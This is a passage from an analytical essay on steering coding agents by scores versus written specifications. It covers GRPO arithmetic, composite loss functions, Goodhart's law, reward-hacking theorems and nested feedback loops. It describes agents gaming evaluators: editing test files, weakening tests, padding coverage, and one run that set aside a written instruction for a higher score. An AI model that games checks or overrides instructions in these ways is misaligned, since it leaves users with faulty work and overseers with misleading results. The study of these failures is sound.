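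Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two pass. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the mean is 0.25. In the simplest version, each attempt's weight is its score minus the mean:

$$A_{\text{pass}} = 1 - 0.25 = +0.75, \qquad A_{\text{fail}} = 0 - 0.25 = -0.25.$$

Training makes the two passing attempts more likely and the six failing ones less likely, in proportion to these weights. GRPO also divides the weights by the standard deviation of the scores, here 0.433, which gives about +1.73 and −0.58. Some variants omit this division. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the standard deviation can be tiny on very easy or very hard problems, and dividing by it can make training unstable.

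Developers who train a model with a score don't have to tell it what the successful attempts did right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which its developers trained on mathematics and code with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The model began checking its own work and correcting its errors without being instructed to. This is probably the best argument for scores over descriptions, because someone writing a specification for good reasoning would have had to think of those habits first.

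If all eight attempts fail, however, the mean is 0, every weight is 0, and the model learns nothing from the problem. The same happens if all eight pass. For a model that passes with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight is uninformative in this way is

$$p^8 + (1-p)^8.$$

The chance that a group of eight attempts teaches the model nothing is below 1% when the solve rate $p$ is 0.5, but 66% when $p$ is 0.05 and 99% when $p$ is 0.001. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied this calculation to 215,608 mathematics problems with known solve rates and found that 44% of groups of eight would teach nothing. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that on hard problems the chance of a useful group is roughly the number of attempts times $p$, so doubling that chance takes twice as much computing.

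*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared versions of models saved during training and found that those with a larger share of all-fail problems performed worse, with a correlation of −0.86. But a weaker model will fail more problems completely whatever the cause of its weakness, so the correlation doesn't measure how much harm the lost training signal did.

### Six parts

All-or-nothing scoring becomes a bigger problem as tasks get longer, because more things have to go right before anything passes. Suppose a program has six parts, and on each attempt each part comes out right with probability 0.1, independently of the others. If the only test checks the whole program, an attempt passes with probability

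$$0.1^6 = 0.000001,$$

and the agent needs a million attempts on average. If the agent can instead see whether each part works, it can retry the first part until it passes, which takes 10 attempts on average, then keep it and move on to the second. All six take about 60 attempts. An agent that retries every unfinished part at once needs only about 24.

An agent can tell from a single score whether a change helped or hurt, provided that the score counts the working parts and the agent changes one part at a time. Any rise or fall must then come from the part it has just changed.

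Training benefits in the same way. With the all-or-nothing test, only about eight in a million groups of eight attempts would contain a pass. If the score were the number of working parts, more than 99% of groups would contain attempts with different scores, so the training program could compare better and worse attempts from the beginning.

The calculation assumes that a part stays right once the agent has fixed it, but in BOBA it often didn't. A score can help with this, since a loop that reruns the old tests will detect the damage and revert the change. A score helps less when the parts have to fit together. A database design might pass its own test and still make the sixth part impossible. Redesigning it would break several working parts for a while, and a strict keep-or-revert rule rejects any change that lowers the score, even temporarily.

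For tasks with no obvious parts to count, *RLVP* (2026) proposes scoring how the agent works as well as whether it succeeds. In its example, four attempts to fix a bug all fail the hidden test. An attempt still earns a bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and loses points for running destructive commands or editing the test files. The four scores then differ, so the model can learn from them. The penalties are fairly safe, because hardly anyone wants an agent to delete files to pass. The bonuses need more care, since an agent can run tests repeatedly without fixing the bug.

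### One loss for a whole project

Most software projects have no single natural measure of success, so some practitioners build one. The developer James Phoenix (2026), in *Synthetic Loss Functions for Agent Swarms*, proposes adding up everything wrong with a project:

$$L = 3L_{\text{reg}} + 2L_{\text{spec}} + 2L_{\text{arch}} + 1.5L_{\text{types}} + L_{\text{tests}} + L_{\text{unknown}} + 0.5L_{\text{ops}}.$$

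Each term counts unresolved problems of one kind:

| Term | What it counts |
|---|---|
| $L_{\text{reg}}$ | Old bugs that have come back |
| $L_{\text{spec}}$ | Departures from the specification |
| $L_{\text{arch}}$ | Structural faults, such as modules that depend on each other in a circle |
| $L_{\text{types}}$ | Errors from type checkers and similar tools |
| $L_{\text{tests}}$ | Failing, unreliable or missing tests |
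| $L_{\text{unknown}}$ | Places where nobody knows whether the code is right, such as untested changes |
| $L_{\text{ops}}$ | Problems in operation, such as memory leaks |

The weights are a suggested starting point. Many agents work on the project at once, and the program that coordinates them accepts only changes that reduce $L$. Phoenix argues that individual agents can therefore be wrong quite often without doing much harm. Work stops when the loss is low and has been flat for several cycles, no old bugs have returned, and the number of unknowns is low. The last condition is sensible because a project could otherwise reach a low loss by not looking for problems.

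The formula makes trade-offs explicit, but someone still has to choose the weights well. Suppose the contacts importer has three failing tests and no other known problems, so that $L = 3$. An agent makes all three tests pass with a change that also drops contacts' second phone numbers. This departure from the specification has a weight of 2, so the loss falls from 3 to 2 and the coordinating program accepts the change. A higher weight for lost data would prevent this, and Phoenix allows for weighting by severity, but whoever sets the weight has to know how much losing a phone number matters to the user. Somebody also has to notice the departure, or the loss will fall to zero despite the lost data.

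Phoenix gives no results from a project run this way, so the formula is unproven as a method for steering one. It is better seen as a way to notice that a project is getting worse, for instance because agents keep reintroducing old bugs.

### What score-driven loops have found

Loops with narrower scores have produced good results, and one of the best documented examples comes from chemistry. In *Optimizing the Optimizer*, Tsypin, Deshchenya and colleagues (2026) had language models improve Sella, a program that finds low-energy shapes for molecules by repeatedly calculating the forces on the atoms and moving them slightly. At the accuracy chemists often need, the force calculations take most of the running time, so the score was the number of calculations a candidate used relative to Sella. Sella was a strong baseline, since it needed the fewest calculations of the 27 configurations of existing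 programs that the researchers tested.

A candidate could lower this score by stopping before it had found a good shape. The researchers therefore required each candidate to run without errors, lower the energy by at least as much as Sella did on average, and then repeat its improvement on a second set of molecules. They used an approximate method for the forces to make the search fast enough to be practical. Testing a candidate on all 469 training structures took 60 to 90 seconds.

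Two models each worked for 66 hours. Claude Fable 5.1's optimiser needed 40% to 73% as many force calculations per molecule as Sella, depending on which of four new sets of structures was used. The better optimiser also needed only 40.2% to 77.2% as many calculations as Sella for the same reduction in energy when it used the accurate but computationally demanding method, which the agent had never used.

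The optimiser from GPT-6 Astra needed 7% to 22% fewer calculations than Sella on three of the sets, but on molecules surrounded by water it needed 19% more and recovered slightly less energy. Claude's optimiser made its largest savings on those molecules. Both optimisers had satisfied the same score and conditions, but the two sets used in the search contained no molecules surrounded by water, so the score could not reflect this difference.

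Shin's experiment produced a similar split. The agent had to combine the forecasts of 23 professional forecasters into one prediction of economic growth in the euro area. It made 661 attempts across three runs, scored on data up to 2016. Shin then tested the results on 2017 to 2025, using data he assembled only after the search had ended. The table gives the forecast error relative to a simple average of the forecasters, so anything below 1 is an improvement.

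| Run | Error on the search data | Error on 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

All three runs beat the best published methods on the search data, but in the later period run 3 did worse than a simple average of the forecasts. That period has only 36 quarters, so the other two runs' advantage could be due to chance.

The runs did better on the score than at following the written instructions. Shin had asked for a way to tune one statistical method and had written "Do not try to combine with other methods", although the same file encouraged combining near-misses if progress stalled. Run 2 forecast best with something quite different from the requested method, while run 3, which stayed closest to that method, forecast worst. Run 2 is a good result for someone who wanted accurate forecasts, but it doesn't show how to tune the method Shin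 asked about.

These tasks all began with a working program and a respectable baseline. In each, an evaluator that the agent could not edit returned a number quickly. That number was close to what people wanted, since chemists want fewer force calculations and economists want smaller errors. When the number left something out, a simple threshold could often account for it. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes the same arrangement for scientific code on graphics processors, where agents improve speed subject to automated checks that the output is still correct.

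Tasks differ in how much their scored cases leave out. Wei's favourite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for better programs and mathematical constructions. One of its problems is to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1. This is the only case that matters, so there are no unscored cases on which a solution could fail. Molecules, economic quarters and the inputs in a test suite, by contrast, are samples from larger populations.

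### Building the score

One objection is that many goals have no score. Wei himself points out that it takes years to find out whether a new diet is healthy, though anyone can propose one in a sentence.

Advocates mostly reply that someone should build the score, and that building it is now the main work. Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by preparing beforehand. An answer key makes a mathematics competition trivial to mark, and good test cases make a program almost as easy to check. Karpathy said in the 2026 talk that almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent. For writing, he suggested using a council of language models as judges. The summary of the talk lists designing evaluations among the skills that are becoming scarcer as code becomes easier to produce.

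One reason to steer agents by a score is that people can reuse its checks. Adding a person with two phone numbers to the contacts tests takes a minute, and every later candidate then has to handle that person correctly. Researchers can also test a score before relying on it. *The Halt Vector* (2026) applied several possible rewards to saved attempts and counted the problems on which all eight attempts would score the same, so the researchers could see whether a reward could teach the model anything before paying for a training run.

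But the reply works only if someone already knows what to measure. The first of Wei's five properties is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and much of the purpose of a specification is to reach that agreement. The programmer Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) similarly points out that AlphaEvolve assumes a human expert has already found the right metric.

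Running the loop doesn't correct a bad choice of metric either. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* describes an agent that was shown several secondary metrics and told why each mattered. This reduced the problem, but the agent never questioned the number it was optimising. People had to look at the results between runs to see what had gone wrong.

Karpathy gives an example from MenuGen, an app he built to illustrate restaurant menus. Users signed in with a Google account and paid through Stripe, a payment service. The agent's code matched payments to accounts by email address, so a user with different addresses for the two could pay and receive nothing. A test with two addresses would have caught this, but anyone who thought of writing it would already have found the mistake. The example also counts against Wei's remark that any layperson can quickly verify whether a website works, because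 a layperson who used the same address for both would have seen nothing wrong.

Karpathy accepts that people still have to take charge of specification and taste. He finds that code from agents often works but is bloated and brittle, probably because AI companies have no good reward for elegance yet. He sees no fundamental obstacle to creating one. Phoenix is more cautious. *Autonomous Loops Need a Scoring Function* (2026), written a month after the composite loss, limits unattended loops to problems with a clear metric, evaluation that takes few resources, and few things to vary. Phoenix argues that architecture and product judgement have no scoring function and should stay with people.

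The remaining option, the council of judges, could in principle score anything. But its members would still be interpreting a description, and most of the models that reviewed programs in BOBA accepted most of the faulty ones. A loop that tries thousands of candidates against such judges has thousands of chances to find a faulty program they will accept.

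## The case that no score can replace the specification

Theorists have studied the effects of optimising imperfect scores in general, and some conclude that no practical score can safely stand in for what people want. Several of their results are theorems, which are guaranteed to hold for a coding agent only if their assumptions fit it.

### Goodhart's law

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers try to use it for control. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits Strathern with the more popular wording, that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

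In the *regressional* variant, the score equals the goal plus random error. Suppose an agent writes 100 versions of a program and keeps the one that ran fastest in a single timing. The winner is probably fast, but it probably also had a lucky run. If real differences in speed and timing errors both follow normal distributions with the same spread, versions that measure 20 milliseconds faster than the mean are really only 10 milliseconds faster on average. The top scorer is still the best choice. *Goodhart Taxonomy*, the post in which Garrabrant first described the variants, recommends estimating its true quality with a second measure whose errors are independent of the first measure's. Held-out tests can provide this second measure.

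The *extremal* variant occurs when a relationship holds for ordinary cases but fails at extreme values. In most codebases, shorter functions are easier to read, but an agent that minimises function length will eventually split the program into thousands of one-line functions that are hard to follow. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

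Suppose that well-tested projects have fewer bugs, partly because careful developers write more tests and also make fewer mistakes. An agent told to raise test coverage, the share of lines that the tests run, can add tests that run every line but check nothing, which leaves the bugs in place. This is the *causal* variant, and it requires someone to intervene on the measure, as an agent can by editing code to raise coverage. *Goodhart Taxonomy* points out that choosing among existing algorithms by their test results can't produce it.

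The *adversarial* variant involves someone else with their own goals. If a company pays programmers for each bug they fix, the programmers can earn more by introducing bugs. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Keeping the measure secret may help, but Garrabrant doubts it would work against a superintelligent adversary.

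*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's law was originally about. This variant is milder than the others, because random error only makes the winner worse than its score suggests, whereas the other variants can make it worse than a candidate with a lower score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, similarly distinguish a *weak* law, under which too much optimisation is useless for the goal, from a *strong* law, under which it does harm. They prove that the law that applies depends on how often the score and the goal differ by an extreme amount. In the timing example, errors of a few milliseconds do little damage. But if the clock occasionally returns zero, a long enough search will select a program because of that fault, however slow the program is.

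### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when improving a proxy could make things worse. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the total reward that a policy $\pi$ earns on average under the proxy and under the true reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi).$$

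In other words, some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward. In the contacts example, replacing program A with program B raises the pass rate but lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is safe even though it ignores the kitchen, because it never ranks one set of rooms above another that is worth more to the owner.

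That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy tosses a coin, cleaning only the attic on heads and nothing on tails, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The attic-and-bedroom proxy scores them 0.5 and 0, but their true values are 0.5 and 1, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues consider the set of all *stochastic* policies, which choose actions with certain probabilities. They prove that a proxy is unhackable on this set only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers every environment with finitely many states and actions. It still holds when the set includes only nearly optimal policies, or only policies with very little randomness.

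The reason is geometric. To calculate a policy's total reward, one multiplies how often it takes each action in each state by the reward for doing so, and adds up the results. A reward therefore acts as a direction in the space of these frequencies, and a policy earns more the further it lies in that direction. Let $a$ be the proxy's direction and $b$ the true reward's, both of length 1, with an angle $\theta$ between them. A step in the direction $v = a - b$ then changes the two rewards by

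$$a\cdot v = 1-\cos\theta > 0, \qquad b\cdot v = \cos\theta - 1 < 0.$$

Small changes to a stochastic policy's probabilities can move it in any direction the environment allows. So a harmful step exists unless the two directions are the same, apart from differences that affect all policies equally. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) uses a similar argument about directions to prove a more general theorem that also covers agents planning with a faulty model of their environment.

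In the same geometry, the disagreement can be mild. If the angle is 10 degrees, a step of length 1 straight up the proxy raises the true reward by $\cos 10^\circ$, or about 0.985. A harmful direction exists, but an optimiser that takes the steepest route up the proxy won't follow it, at least until something blocks that route.

The theorem also has exceptions. Skalse and colleagues prove that every finite set of policies has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor a copy of the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from their statement, which is that the policies' action frequencies must not all lie on one line. Deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state, form a finite set in these environments. Some infinite sets also allow such proxies.

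These exceptions have limited practical use. The proof for finite sets starts from the true reward and changes it until two policies it ranked differently become equal. Someone who could do this would already have the true reward and wouldn't need a proxy. Still, optimisers do differ in whether their options are finite. A search loop that chooses among a few hundred finished programs has a finite set, whereas training adjusts a model's probabilities continuously.

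The theorem rules out a simplified reward that is safe under any amount of optimisation, and in practice people write simplified rewards. It doesn't prove that an adequate reward can't exist, since a proxy with exactly the right ranking would be safe. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines when a reward can express a designer's preferences, including cases where the designer and the agent observe different things.

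### Leaving something out

A hackable proxy could mislead, and *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes conditions under which a proxy eventually must. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The person gives a robot a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value.

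One of their examples is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The proxy includes only the first two. The true value is the sum of all four attributes, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. As the system increases the proxy, the true value at first rises, then levels off and falls.

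Two attributes are enough to see why. Suppose an agent divides its effort between a program's features, $x$, and its reliability, $y$. The true value is $x + y$, but the score counts only features. Effort is limited by

$$x^2 + y^2 \le 100,$$

which means that each further improvement costs more than the last. The agent starts with a reliable program that does little, and it always uses the whole budget.

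| Features (the score) | Reliability | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Along this path, a small gain in features lowers reliability by $x/y$ times as much. At the start, adding one unit of features lowers reliability by about 0.3 units, which is a good trade. When features reach 7.07, the loss equals the gain, and at 9.6 the loss is about 3.4 times the gain. The score rises throughout, so it doesn't show when the agent has gone too far.

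Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum. Whether this is disastrous depends on two conditions. Roughly, pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. If both conditions hold, optimising any fixed incomplete proxy without limit eventually drives the person's welfare below any given level, whatever optimisation method the robot uses.

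Software meets these conditions only in part. In the example, reliability can't fall below zero, so the true value never drops below 10. Some things the score omits also don't compete for resources. If keeping a second phone number takes one extra line of code, an agent has little reason to leave it out, though it may do so by oversight. The model fits better when work on the score displaces other work, as it did with the missing ruler in Schillace's word processor.

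Adding a missing attribute to the score can create another problem if the attribute is only a means to the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can visit a useful intermediate state or go on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward $M$, but then sends the agent back to a state that takes a very long time to leave. If the proxy adds a reward of just $M/20$ for each step in the intermediate state, the agent does best by staying there forever. Bonuses for running tests carry the same risk for a coding agent unless the designer caps them.

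### Limited search

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the tendency to exploit a flawed proxy "an inevitable consequence" of compressed objectives, unconstrained optimisation and static evaluation, but real optimisation always has constraints and may stop while the proxy and the goal still agree. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition of hackability even includes cases where excellent behaviour scores badly on the proxy. An agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that the proxy wouldn't reward it for doing so.

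In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues measured how often optimising a proxy too strongly reduces the true reward in small simulated environments, such as grids and trees. For each environment they drew a true reward at random and built ten proxies, each further from it than the last. They then optimised each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

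So the effect was common but far from inevitable. The percentage depends on how the researchers generated the proxies, and a run without a drop may still have ended poorly. Their explanation for the drop uses the same geometry as the hackability theorem. The policies available to an agent form a solid shape with flat faces and corners. At first, increasing the proxy reward usually also increases the true reward. When the agent reaches a face, it has to turn, and if the proxy is too far from the true reward, the new direction can lower the true reward.

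Karwowski and colleagues also derive an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the drop. But stopping at the right time requires some knowledge of how far the proxy might be from the goal. In the two-attribute example, the best place to stop is at 7.07 features, and the feature count alone doesn't identify that point.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more lenient definition of reward hacking, under which a policy is hacking only if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than a baseline policy, such as typical human driving. If the first row of the table is the baseline, an agent that stops at nine features has passed the peak but isn't hacking, because its true value of about 13.4 is not below the baseline. An agent that continues to ten features is hacking, because its true value falls below the baseline. This definition is closer to what a software team would worry about,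 since a program that has improved less than it could have is still better than it was.

Long tasks leave less room for error. Karwowski and colleagues found that the drop was less severe for agents trained to focus on immediate reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans with an inaccurate model of the world, such as a test environment that differs slightly from the real one. Let $\delta$ be the largest error in the model's probabilities for what happens next, and let $H$ be roughly the number of steps that count. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the model and the real world can't rank two policies in opposite orders with both differences greater than

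$$H^2\delta.$$

With an error of $\delta = 0.0001$, this limit is 0.01 for ten steps and 1 for a hundred. The largest possible total reward grows from 10 to 100, so the potential loss as a share of that total is ten times as large. Actual losses may be much smaller than these limits.

A different objection is that a trained agent does not necessarily aim for a high score. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, but the model may learn to do as the user asks. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) gives this some support. In its coding environment, visible hacking appeared only in models for which direct probing also found a measurable grasp of the evaluator. Training models to follow instructions and human preferences appeared to strengthen this grasp, while safety behaviour partly suppressed the hacking. So a model can have learned how to exploit an evaluator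 and still not do it.

This objection is strong against predictions about an agent's motives, but weaker against the theorems, which don't involve motives. A keep-or-revert loop has no motives, but it will still keep a worse program whenever that program scores higher. An honest agent reduces this risk by proposing fewer such programs, but doesn't eliminate it.

### Reading an objective as evidence

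If people can't write a complete objective, an agent could treat what they do write as a clue to what they want. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) develops this idea using the example of a robot that has to reach a target. Its designer expects grass and dirt paths, so they reward the robot for moving quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then encounters lava, which the designer never thought of and gave no penalty. If the robot takes the reward literally, it may drive straight through the lava.

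Their robot instead asks which true rewards could have led a competent designer to write this one for the places the designer had in mind. Let $w$ be a possible set of true weights for the terrain types. Let $\tilde\phi$ record how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the written reward $\tilde w$ in the training environment. The probability of $w$ is then

$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{e^{\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi}}{Z(w)}\,P(w),$$

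where $P(w)$ is its probability beforehand, $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards, and $Z(w)$ adjusts for how well other written rewards would have done. The training environment has no lava, so changing the weight for lava changes nothing except possibly $P(w)$. The written reward is evidence about grass and dirt, and it leaves the robot as uncertain about lava as it was before.

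A robot that is uncertain about the reward can still act unsafely. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, a route through one lava square takes five steps, and a route around it takes eight. The robot considers rewards of −10, 0 and +10 for the lava square equally likely. The short route has an expected reward of −5 and the long one −8, so a robot that maximises expected reward enters the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot plan for the worst case. The short route's worst-case reward is −15 and the long one's is still −8, so the robot goes around.

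In simulation, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward literally. It also did better in a harder version, where it had no lava detector and had to work from raw sensor readings. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid unexpected things of value, such as a pot of gold, and it can't infer a true reward that isn't among the possibilities it considers. The researchers expected that using the robot's uncertainty about the true reward well would depend mainly on asking the designer.

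Later work built on the same idea. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), designers write a separate reward for each environment, and the method combines these rewards as evidence about a common goal. This was easier for the designers and gave better results. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against a set of plausible proxies, so the policy gains less from exploiting the quirks of any one.

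Coding agents could read tests this way too. A test is fairly good evidence of what its writer wanted for the input it covers and similar ones, but poor evidence about inputs the writer never considered. An agent that did so would treat unfamiliar cases cautiously, for instance by keeping data it had no instructions to delete, even if every test would still pass with the data gone. But a specification's author also has particular situations in mind, so the specification has to be read the same way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to how people interpret ordinary speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so.

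### Incomplete contracts

Lawyers and economists have long dealt with contracts that leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's reward to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Such contracts are usually impossible to write because people can't think of every circumstance, working out and drafting more terms may not be worth the effort, and some important things, such as how honestly a mechanic diagnosed a fault, are hard for a court to verify. Someone designing a score faces all three problems, including the third whenever something that matters can't be checked automatically.

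The main example is a worker who earns a fixed amount for each box moved across a room. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot that earns reward only for boxes has no reason to do the same. The worker's contract differs because courts, customs and ordinary decency add implied terms to it. A worker who smashed the vase might have to pay for it, lose the job or feel ashamed.

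A designer could add a penalty for broken vases, or for disturbing anything at all, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that such a rule would work everywhere. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about the vase, though those people may care a great deal if it is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that an AI system needs to be able to consult the norms that apply where it is working, because writing all of those norms into it would be as impossible as writing a complete contract.

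This is probably the best theoretical argument for keeping a specification in ordinary language. Language models have learned a great deal about human norms from text, so "merge duplicates" can carry implied terms for them much as it does for a person, while a pass rate carries none. The analogy is weaker on enforcement because a coding agent, unlike a contractor, has no savings or reputation to lose. Its training therefore has to make it respect terms that nobody wrote down.

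The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that when important work is hard to measure, it can be better to weaken the reward for work that is easy to measure. Paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, encourages them to spend time on test preparation instead of creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better even though the scores are available. For a coding agent, this suggests setting a pass mark for something like speed and giving no credit beyond it, so that the agent doesn't make code less readable to save a few milliseconds.

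### Changing the score along the way

The parties to a contract sometimes leave it incomplete on purpose, because they expect to know more later and plan to renegotiate. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the same approach can work for a proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and chooses a new proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most. They call an attribute's importance its *sensitivity*, which is how much true value a little more of the limited resource would add if the robot spent it on that attribute. In the example of features and reliability, the sensitivities are

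$$\frac{1}{2x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{1}{2y}.$$

At the start, these values are about 0.18 for features and 0.05 for reliability, so counting features is the right choice. Once there are eight features, the values are about 0.06 and 0.08, so the person should switch the score to reliability.

The guarantee requires the robot to be efficient, meaning it takes from unmentioned attributes only what it needs to improve the mentioned ones. Without that assumption, a robot could do great damage for a tiny gain, and the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off immediately. The robot could instead be made to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard when there are many and nobody has listed them. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a less demanding guarantee for a related method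 that uses feedback to correct a proxy. Optimising the repaired proxy provably does no worse than a reference policy on the true reward.

Choosing a new proxy also requires someone who can observe the attributes that the score omits. That person has to check often enough that the robot doesn't move far between checks, because each proxy is reliable only near the state it was chosen for. A coding agent may make hundreds of edits before anyone reviews its work.

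## Running a test-suite loop inside a loop with rare feedback

A person who wants to correct a score along the way has to decide how often to look at the work. Checking every edit would use up the time the agent was supposed to save, and checking only at the end may be too late. The usual compromise is to run two loops, one inside the other. In the *inner loop*, the agent edits the program, runs the tests and edits again. In the *outer loop*, users, experts or a real deployment judge the result, which costs far more than running the tests and happens rarely.

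### From minutes to weeks

One round of this arrangement works as follows:

1. A developer writes a specification and some tests.
2. The agent edits the program and runs the tests until the program satisfies a *gate*, a rule such as "all tests pass".
3. The developer spends one outer check on the program, for instance by giving it to ten trial users.
4. If the users find a problem that the tests missed, the developer revises the specification, the tests or both.
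5. The agent starts again from step 2.

In the contacts example, program B passes all ten tests and goes to the trial users, one of whom loses a phone number. The developer adds a test file containing a person with two numbers. B now fails the test suite, and the agent has to fix it before another user sees it. The complaint has become a check that the agent can run thousands of times without involving a user. Program D, which drops photographs, will still pass until someone complains and the developer adds a test for that.

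Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes three nested loops in *Three Key Loops for Building Great Software*. The inner loop runs tests, the middle loop is the developer's own review, and the outer loop brings in feedback from the outside world.

| Loop | Who or what gives the feedback | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic coding | The agent's own tests and checks | Every few minutes |
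| Developer feedback | The developer, looking at the product | Tens of minutes to hours |
| External feedback | Friends, early testers, experiments on live users | Hours to weeks |

An agent that runs its tests every five minutes will run them 2,016 times during a one-week user trial, so nearly all the feedback it gets that week comes from the tests.

Ng's example is a typing app for his daughter. The agent worked for about an hour at a time and checked its work in a web browser. Ng then changed his mind several times about the visual design, the cat costumes that the child could unlock, and the way an adult would log in. A test suite couldn't have caught the earlier choices as faults, because Ng only worked out what he wanted by looking at the app. So the slower loops both check the work and change what counts as correct. Ng expects people to keep this role as long as they know things about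 the users that the AI system doesn't.

In *Humans and Agents in Software Engineering Loops*, Morris (2026) writes that when the result disappoints, a developer "in the loop" corrects the program, while one "on the loop" changes the harness that produced it. Adding the test with two phone numbers changes the harness. Morris would eventually let agents recommend such changes and would apply some of them automatically. That saves more time, but an agent that can change the tests can also weaken them, so somebody also has to get the rule for approving changes right.

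A gate can be very simple. *Practical Loop Engineering* describes a command in the coding tool Claude Code that takes a stopping condition, which a second model checks whenever the agent tries to stop. In the example, the condition is a score of at least 90 from Lighthouse, a tool that audits web pages, and the agent gets at most five tries. Without such a limit, an agent given a condition it couldn't meet would never stop.

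### Gate or weighted sum

A developer who has both test results and user feedback could instead combine them. Let $s$ be the share of tests that a program passes and $u$ the share of trial users who are satisfied. With equal weights, the combined score is

$$0.5\,s + 0.5\,u.$$

Suppose three of the ten contacts tests now check that strangers can't read the address book, and a new program, E, fails all three. The trial users like E because none of them tried to break in.

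| Program | Tests passed | Satisfied users | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: keeps everything, unsorted | 90% | 100% | 0.95 |
| B: drops second phone numbers | 100% | 60% | 0.80 |
| E: exposes the address book | 70% | 100% | 0.85 |

The combined score ranks E above B because users' satisfaction offsets a leak they couldn't see. A gate that requires passing 90% of the tests would remove E, and users would then choose A over B. Requiring every test to pass would also remove A, leaving only B. The sensible rule here is to make the privacy tests compulsory and drop the alphabetical test.

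A weighted sum also requires a value of $u$ for every candidate, and user trials are too expensive to run on each one. Between trials, the agent can raise only $s$, so in practice it optimises the test results. Under a gate, once a program has passed the tests, further work on them doesn't raise its score. A weighted sum makes more sense when both signals are easy to measure for every candidate and a gain in one really does make up for a shortfall in the other.

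Shin's forecasting experiment had restrictions of both kinds. The agent was allowed to edit only one file, and Shin notes that a program can detect any other edit and treat the attempt as failed. Better forecasts could not make up for breaking that rule. The instruction not to combine methods existed only in prose, and the agent traded it off against the score.

### What a gate is worth

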